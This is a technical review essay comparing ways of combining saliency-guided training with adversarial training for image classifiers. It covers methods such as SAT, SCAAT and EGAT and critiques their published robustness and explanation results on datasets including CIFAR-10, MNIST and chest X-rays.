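Saliency-guided training is too unpredictable to serve as a defence, because published comparisons give conflicting results on whether it helps or hurts robustness. Anyone who wants both clean saliency maps and resistance to attack has to add another method, usually adversarial training. Researchers have combined the two in several ways, and most of the robustness they report seems to come from adversarial training.

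### What adversarial training costs

Adversarial training looks for the weights that do best against the worst perturbation within the budget:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

For each batch, PGD approximately solves the inner maximization, which is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimization is ordinary training on the resulting images. With $T$ attack steps, each update needs about $T+1$ forward and backward passes instead of one, so training against ten-step PGD takes roughly eleven times as long as standard training.

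It also lowers clean accuracy. In Bhusal and colleagues' experiments, clean accuracy fell from 90.9% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 89.9% to 79.9% on Fashion-MNIST.

The gains from combined methods should be measured against what adversarial training achieves alone. The leaderboard RobustBench ranks published models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, and its best CIFAR-10 models had passed 70% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 by 2023. Those models are very large and were trained on millions of extra generated images. A ResNet-18 is a fairer comparison for the networks in this literature, and in experiments by Ganz and colleagues, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 reached 37.59%.

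By that standard, the 54.3% accuracy under PGD that Bhusal and colleagues report for CIFAR-10 looks too high. They trained with a perturbation budget of 0.1, or about 25/255. If they tested at the same budget without rescaling the pixel values, their network would be far more robust than the ResNet-18 of Ganz and colleagues, which was tested at a third of that budget. A smaller test budget or rescaled pixel values would explain the figure.

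### Masking first or perturbing first

There are two obvious orders in which to combine masking with an attack. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2022), in *Saliency Guided Adversarial Training for Learning Generalizable Features*, mask the image first and then perturb the masked copy $\tilde{x}$. Their loss is

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(\tilde{x}+\delta)\right).$$

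Guesmi and colleagues perturb the image first, giving $x' = x + \delta$, and then mask the pixels with the lowest gradients in the perturbed image. With $\tilde{x}'$ for the result, their loss is

$$L(\theta, x, y) + L(\theta, x', y) + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(f_\theta(\tilde{x}')\,\|\,f_\theta(x)\right).$$

Li and colleagues expect masking to remove irrelevant features and the attack to remove shortcuts, so they mask the image before attacking it. Guesmi and colleagues argue that the features that let the model still classify a perturbed image correctly are worth keeping, so they choose which pixels to keep only after they have attacked the image.

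The order of masking and attack also determines how much of the attack the penalty covers. In the four-pixel example, a shift of 0.1 per pixel lowers the score by 0.6. If masking comes first, the attack changes all four pixels of the masked copy, and the penalty covers the full drop of 0.6. If the attack comes first, masking the two faint pixels erases the attacker's changes there, and only 0.5 remains. With signed sorting, masking would replace the second and fourth pixels, leaving 0.35. The extra term $L(\theta, x', y)$ compensates by training the model on the complete attack.

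Guesmi and colleagues compared both orders on MNIST under PGD with a budget of 0.2:

| Training | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|
| Standard | 16.36% |
| Adversarial training with FGSM | 8.33% |
| Saliency-guided training alone | 49.08% |
| Mask, then perturb | 48.95% |
| Perturb, then mask | 55.69% |

Masking and then perturbing did no better than saliency-guided training alone. Perturbing and then masking gained another 6.6 points, but saliency-guided training alone, which uses no attacks, had already achieved 83% of the total gain over standard training.

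The losses differ in more than their order, so the table doesn't show that perturbing first is better. Only the loss of Guesmi and colleagues trains the model to give perturbed images their true label, and it reverses the KL penalty. The training budget could matter too. In their own experiments, Li and colleagues trained with FGSM at budgets between 0.01 and 0.05. If the MNIST comparison kept those values, the test budget was at least four times the training budget, and training on the attack would probably have helped little. To isolate the effect of order, one would train both versions at the same budget, with and without the extra label term.

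The more serious gap is that Guesmi and colleagues did not train a baseline network with PGD, and their FGSM-trained network had evidently failed. Mądry and colleagues reported about 89% on MNIST for a PGD-trained network at the larger budget of 0.3. The combined method's 55.69% at a budget of 0.2 is so much lower that, even though the networks differ, the method probably does worse than ordinary adversarial training on this dataset. On CIFAR-10, Guesmi and colleagues report a gain of more than 30 points over standard training under FGSM at 0.025, but again without a PGD-trained network for comparison.

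With ten attack steps, adversarial training alone needs about 11 passes per update, masking first needs about 13, and perturbing first needs about 14. Computing time is therefore not a strong argument against either combination, and someone who has the hardware for PGD training can also add masking and test whether it helps.

### The chest X-ray experiments

Li and colleagues developed their method for a different problem, in which a diagnostic model works at one hospital but fails at another. They did not test their models against adversarial attacks, reasoning that medical systems are fairly closed and mostly receive clean images.

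The researchers fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to detect COVID-19 in 6,334 chest X-rays and tested it on held-out images from the same dataset and on a second dataset. They scored the model by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random positive image above a random negative one.

| Training | Same dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Adversarial training with FGSM | 0.76 | 0.81 |
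| Mask, then perturb | 0.80 | 0.82 |

Saliency-guided training alone averaged 0.79 over the two datasets, and the combined method averaged 0.81. The standard model lost the most on the second dataset, which fits the idea that it had learned shortcuts. But most of the improvement there came with adversarial training alone, and masking added only 0.01.

The second dataset is also an odd test. Li and colleagues point out that it is easier, because its negative images come from healthy people, while those in the first dataset may show other lung diseases. Its positive images come from public online sources and its negative ones from a single hospital, so differences in image quality could also affect the scores. The score on this dataset was 0.78 at a masked fraction of 5%, 0.82 at 10% and 0.79 at 15%, which looks more like noise than a real optimum at 10%.

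Li and colleagues deliberately sort pixels by signed gradient, which matters for the dispute over saliency-guided training. They argue that pixels with strongly negative gradients may belong to background objects that mislead the model, so masking those pixels should help the model use the foreground. That may be true of some X-rays, but as the 4-by-4 example showed, such pixels can also hold valid evidence against a class.

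Guesmi and colleagues describe their masking in almost the same notation and chose the same values, $k$ = 10% and $\lambda$ = 1, which makes it more likely that they also used signed sorting. Their remark that irrelevant features have gradients close to zero does not rule this out, since Li and colleagues make the same remark and sort by signed gradient.

### Saliency maps as ready-made perturbations

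Most of the computation in adversarial training goes into generating a new attack for every batch. To avoid this, *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness* proposes saliency-based adversarial training (SAT), which takes the perturbation from a saliency map prepared in advance. SAT shifts each pixel by up to 8/255 against the direction that supports the true class. Early in training, most of the shifts are random, and the map gradually determines more of them.

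The map can come from an already trained "teacher" network, or it can be a bounding box or outline that someone has drawn around the object. With a box or outline, SAT darkens everything inside and brightens everything outside. This takes almost no computation, but the resulting change is not much like a real attack, which brightens some of the object's pixels and darkens others.

The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy under five-step PGD. Its saliency maps come from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that keeps only positive influences.

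| Training | 1/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47.71% | 0.28% |
| Uniform random noise | 61.23% | 2.56% |
| SAT, maps from a standard teacher | 10.87% | 0.0% |
| SAT, maps from an adversarially trained teacher | 63.33% | 3.69% |
| PGD training | 77.89% | 61.18% |
| PGD training combined with SAT, robust teacher | 80.72% | 62.49% |

With a robust teacher, SAT beat random noise by only one or two points, and both were far below PGD training at 4/255. Bounding boxes did no better on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, where accuracy at 1/255 was 9.79% with SAT, 9.45% with noise and 18.91% with PGD training.

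Maps from the standard teacher made the network far easier to fool than standard training did. Perhaps the network learned to recognise the shift itself, which depends on the true class and so reveals it. On CIFAR-100, however, a standard teacher's maps did help when averaged over noisy copies of the image, so the type of map also matters.

One SAT network, trained on CIFAR-100 with saliency maps from a robust teacher, learned to withstand the saliency-based shift used in its training, but an attacker can choose a different perturbation. At 4/255, the network kept 62.99% accuracy under that shift but only 4.22% under PGD.

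SAT is more useful as a supplement to PGD training. On two datasets that come with boxes or outlines, training that randomly alternated between SAT and PGD perturbations was slightly more robust than PGD training and took about 50% to 70% as long. Without such annotations, someone has to train a teacher model first, and the best teachers were themselves adversarially trained. Five-step PGD is a weak attack, so gains of one or two points need confirmation with a stronger attack.

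### Attacking only the background

*SCAAT* (Xu, Qin and colleagues, 2023) replaces the random values used in masking with values chosen by an attack. It ranks pixels by absolute gradient, leaves the high-gradient ones unchanged, and runs four PGD steps on the rest to change the model's output as much as possible. A penalty then encourages the model to give similar outputs for the original and perturbed images.

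The share of pixels under attack differs between images. After a warm-up period, an image's share rises if the model still classifies the perturbed image correctly and falls if it doesn't. An image with a large empty background therefore ends up with a larger share.

Xu and colleagues compared their method with standard and saliency-guided training. In the table, "Drop" is the average fall in the prediction score as random pixels replace up to 20% of the image, starting with the faintest regions. A smaller drop means the faint regions matter less to the prediction. For PCAM, a collection of microscope images of lymph nodes, the first column gives AUROC instead of accuracy.

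| ResNet-18 | Accuracy: standard / saliency-guided / SCAAT | Drop: standard / saliency-guided / SCAAT |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.0% / 89.2% / 90.5% | 0.220 / 0.0146 / 0.0002 |
| ImageNet | 68.7% / 65.3% / 68.2% | 0.0852 / 0.0421 / 0.0010 |
| PCAM | 0.928 / 0.911 / 0.933 | 0.0032 / 0.0063 / 0.0002 |

SCAAT made networks less sensitive to random pixels than saliency-guided training did, even though only saliency-guided training uses random pixels in training. SCAAT also reduced clean accuracy less. A VGG-16 on ImageNet lost six points with saliency-guided training and less than one with SCAAT.

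The PCAM results suggest a problem with saliency-guided training itself. Compared with the standard network, its maps were sparser but the drop roughly doubled, so the regions that looked unimportant mattered more.

These results concern explanations, and the main experiments don't include an attack on the predictions. SCAAT may not add much robustness, because its training would leave the high-gradient half of the pixels untouched, and in the 4-by-4 example, attacking that half alone was enough to change the answer. If the share of pixels attacked in training is close to 100%, the method becomes something like ordinary adversarial training. Attacking the two halves separately would show how much protection a SCAAT model has.

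### Cleaner maps without masking

Adversarial training may already achieve some of the aims of saliency-guided training. It tends to make saliency maps sparser, an effect Lunk and colleagues explain for two-layer networks. In *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, Gong, Dou and Farnia use this effect deliberately to shape saliency maps.

Instead of giving the attacker a fixed budget, they charge a price $h(\delta)$ for each perturbation. To first order, the most that an attacker can gain is

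$$\max_\delta \left\{ g^\top \delta - h(\delta) \right\} = h^*(g),$$

where $g$ is the loss gradient and $h^*$ is the Fenchel conjugate of $h$. Training against this attacker penalises $h^*(g)$, so one can choose a penalty that produces the desired kind of map and work out the matching price. The usual ℓ∞ budget is the case where changes within the budget are free and larger ones are infinitely expensive, which gives the penalty $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$.

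Another choice is the elastic net penalty, $\varepsilon_1\|g\|_1 + \varepsilon_2\|g\|_2^2$. The best attack then shifts each pixel by $\varepsilon_1 + 2\varepsilon_2|g_i|$ in the harmful direction, so pixels with larger gradients move further. A version of the penalty that groups pixels into patches encourages connected regions on the saliency map.

Gong and colleagues trained EfficientNet models on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The Gini index measures sparsity, and a higher DiffROAR means the high-gradient pixels are more informative than the low-gradient ones.

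| Training | Clean accuracy | Gini index | DiffROAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.04% | 46.53% | 1.81% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.01 | 90.46% | 56.73% | 2.95% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.10 | 78.85% | 65.53% | 1.97% |
| Elastic net, ε₁ = 0.01, ε₂ = 0.05 | 87.67% | 57.35% | 3.24% |

A small budget made the maps sparser without lowering clean accuracy. The largest budget gave the sparsest maps but lowered clean accuracy by ten points, and its DiffROAR was hardly better than that of standard training, so sparser maps were not always more informative. Adding the penalty directly to the loss, without an attack, did not produce structured maps. Gong and colleagues attribute this to difficult optimisation.

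Their main robustness test attacks the saliency maps, not the predictions, so it doesn't show how hard these models are to fool. A perturbation budget small enough to preserve clean accuracy probably also gives less protection.

### Steady under noise, unsteady for the output

A sparse map is of limited use if it changes whenever the image changes slightly. Bhusal and colleagues measure a map's stability in two ways. Input-side stability is the similarity between an image's map and the map of a noisy copy that the model assigns to the same class. Output-side stability compares the change in the map with the change in the model's class scores, so a model does badly if its map changes a lot while its scores barely change.

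Adversarial training improved input-side stability and made the saliency maps sparser, raising the Gini index on CIFAR-10 from 0.49 to 0.68. But it worsened output-side stability on all three datasets. On ImageNette, for example, the measure rose from 2.74 to 2.88 (lower is better).

The two findings are compatible because output-side stability is a ratio: the change in the map divided by the change in the scores. As an invented example, suppose noise changes a standard model's map by 20% and its scores by 0.5, a ratio of 0.4. After adversarial training, the same noise changes the map by 10% and the scores by 0.2, a ratio of 0.5. The ratio gets worse even though the map is steadier, because the change in the scores shrank by a larger factor. A worse ratio therefore doesn't prove that users will see the explanation change more often, so researchers should report the change in the map separately.

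For a one-layer model $H(w^\top x)$, Bhusal and colleagues prove that a small change $\delta$ to the image can change the gradient map by at most

$$\sup_z |H''(z)| \cdot \|w\|_2^2 \cdot \|\delta\|_2.$$

Saliency maps are stable if the weights are small and the function $H$ has low curvature. Adversarial training encourages small weights, but its objective doesn't directly limit the curvature of $H$.

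Their remedy is to blur the features inside the network. After the first convolutional or residual block, they apply a Gaussian filter to each feature map, mix the blurred maps with learned weights and add the result to the originals. On Fashion-MNIST, this reduced the output-side measure from 13.12 to 11.77, still worse than the 11.03 of standard training. On CIFAR-10, it barely changed, from 2.55 to 2.54. Robust accuracy stayed within about 1.5 points of adversarial training alone, though clean accuracy on ImageNette fell by another 4.2 points. In a user study, 65 participants rated the saliency maps from the blurred networks as more sufficient and trustworthy.

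### Does an explanation term add robustness?

Chen and colleagues combine adversarial training with guidance for the saliency map in a method they call explanation-guided adversarial training (EGAT). Its loss has four parts:

$$L_{\text{cls}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{adv}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{egl}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{reg}}.$$

$L_{\text{cls}}$ is the usual classification loss. $L_{\text{adv}}$ keeps both the prediction and the saliency map stable under a PGD attack, $L_{\text{egl}}$ encourages the map to resemble a greyscale copy of the image, and $L_{\text{reg}}$ applies to mixtures of training images. The maps come from Grad-CAM, which uses the network's internal features rather than the input gradient.

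The full method was much more robust than standard training on all eight datasets under ten-step PGD with a budget of 0.02. Its accuracy under attack ranged from 42% to 98%, compared with 4% to 39% for standard training. Clean accuracy fell by at most 1.1 points.

To find out what the greyscale term contributes, Chen and colleagues also trained the method without it:

| Dataset | Accuracy under PGD, with the term | Without the term | Comprehensiveness, with the term | Without the term |
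|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 98.23% | 97.34% | 9.65 | 3.40 |
| LabelMe | 55.66% | 55.66% | 19.71 | 26.28 |
| SUN09 | 52.19% | 55.23% | 16.40 | 23.49 |
| VOC2007 | 45.18% | 47.59% | 25.70 | 24.81 |
| Location 38 | 54.52% | 54.33% | 62.75 | 63.49 |
| Location 43 | 48.34% | 49.60% | 57.02 | 60.45 |
| Location 46 | 42.40% | 42.82% | 58.44 | 37.73 |
| Location 100 | 55.27% | 62.40% | 86.47 | 59.66 |

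Dropping the term left robust accuracy the same or higher on six of the eight datasets, so the robustness comes mainly from the rest of the loss.

Chen and colleagues say that the term improves explanations enough to justify its drawbacks, but their results only partly support this. Comprehensiveness, where higher is better, improved on four of the eight datasets and got worse on the other four. Sufficiency improved on only two. The gains at two camera locations are large, so the term may suit some kinds of image, but it does not reliably improve explanations.

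The version without the term still stabilises the maps and mixes images, so it isn't plain PGD training either. The attacks all need gradients or a generative model, and a test with AutoAttack would make the results easier to compare with other defences. Chen and colleagues report only 16% more training time per epoch, presumably compared with another slow method, since multi-step PGD alone takes several times as long as standard training.

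### Choosing by need

The right choice depends on whether anyone is likely to attack the classifier and whether anyone will use its saliency maps.

| Need | Start with | Cost | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations only | Saliency-guided training or SCAAT | About 3 or 2.5 times the training time, and up to six points of clean accuracy for saliency-guided training | Replacing faint pixels changes the output, or the map ranks pixels no better than a standard model's |
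| Robustness only | Adversarial training with PGD | About 11 times the training time with ten steps, and roughly ten points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 | High accuracy under FGSM but not PGD, or under PGD but not AutoAttack |
| Both | Adversarial training, with an explanation term only if the maps need it | The cost of adversarial training, plus about a fifth to a quarter more time for masking | The extra term lowers accuracy under AutoAttack, or the maps are no better with it than without it |

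If explanations are the only goal, SCAAT has the better published results, although they come from its inventors. Choosing on that basis assumes that nobody will try to fool the model. If someone might, the standard model should be tested against the same attacks, because saliency-guided training may have made the classifier easier to fool.

Chen and colleagues themselves consider adversarial training without the explanation term a reasonable choice when robustness is the only goal. No published comparison shows that masking improves a properly trained PGD baseline, so it has no clear role here.

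Someone who needs both robustness and good saliency maps should train the adversarial model first and test its maps with pixel removal and DiffROAR. If the maps aren't good enough, the next step is to add masking or another explanation term, then repeat all the attacks and map tests on the models with and without the addition and on a random-masking control. For a medical or financial system whose explanations people will audit, the tests should also include attacks on the map itself.
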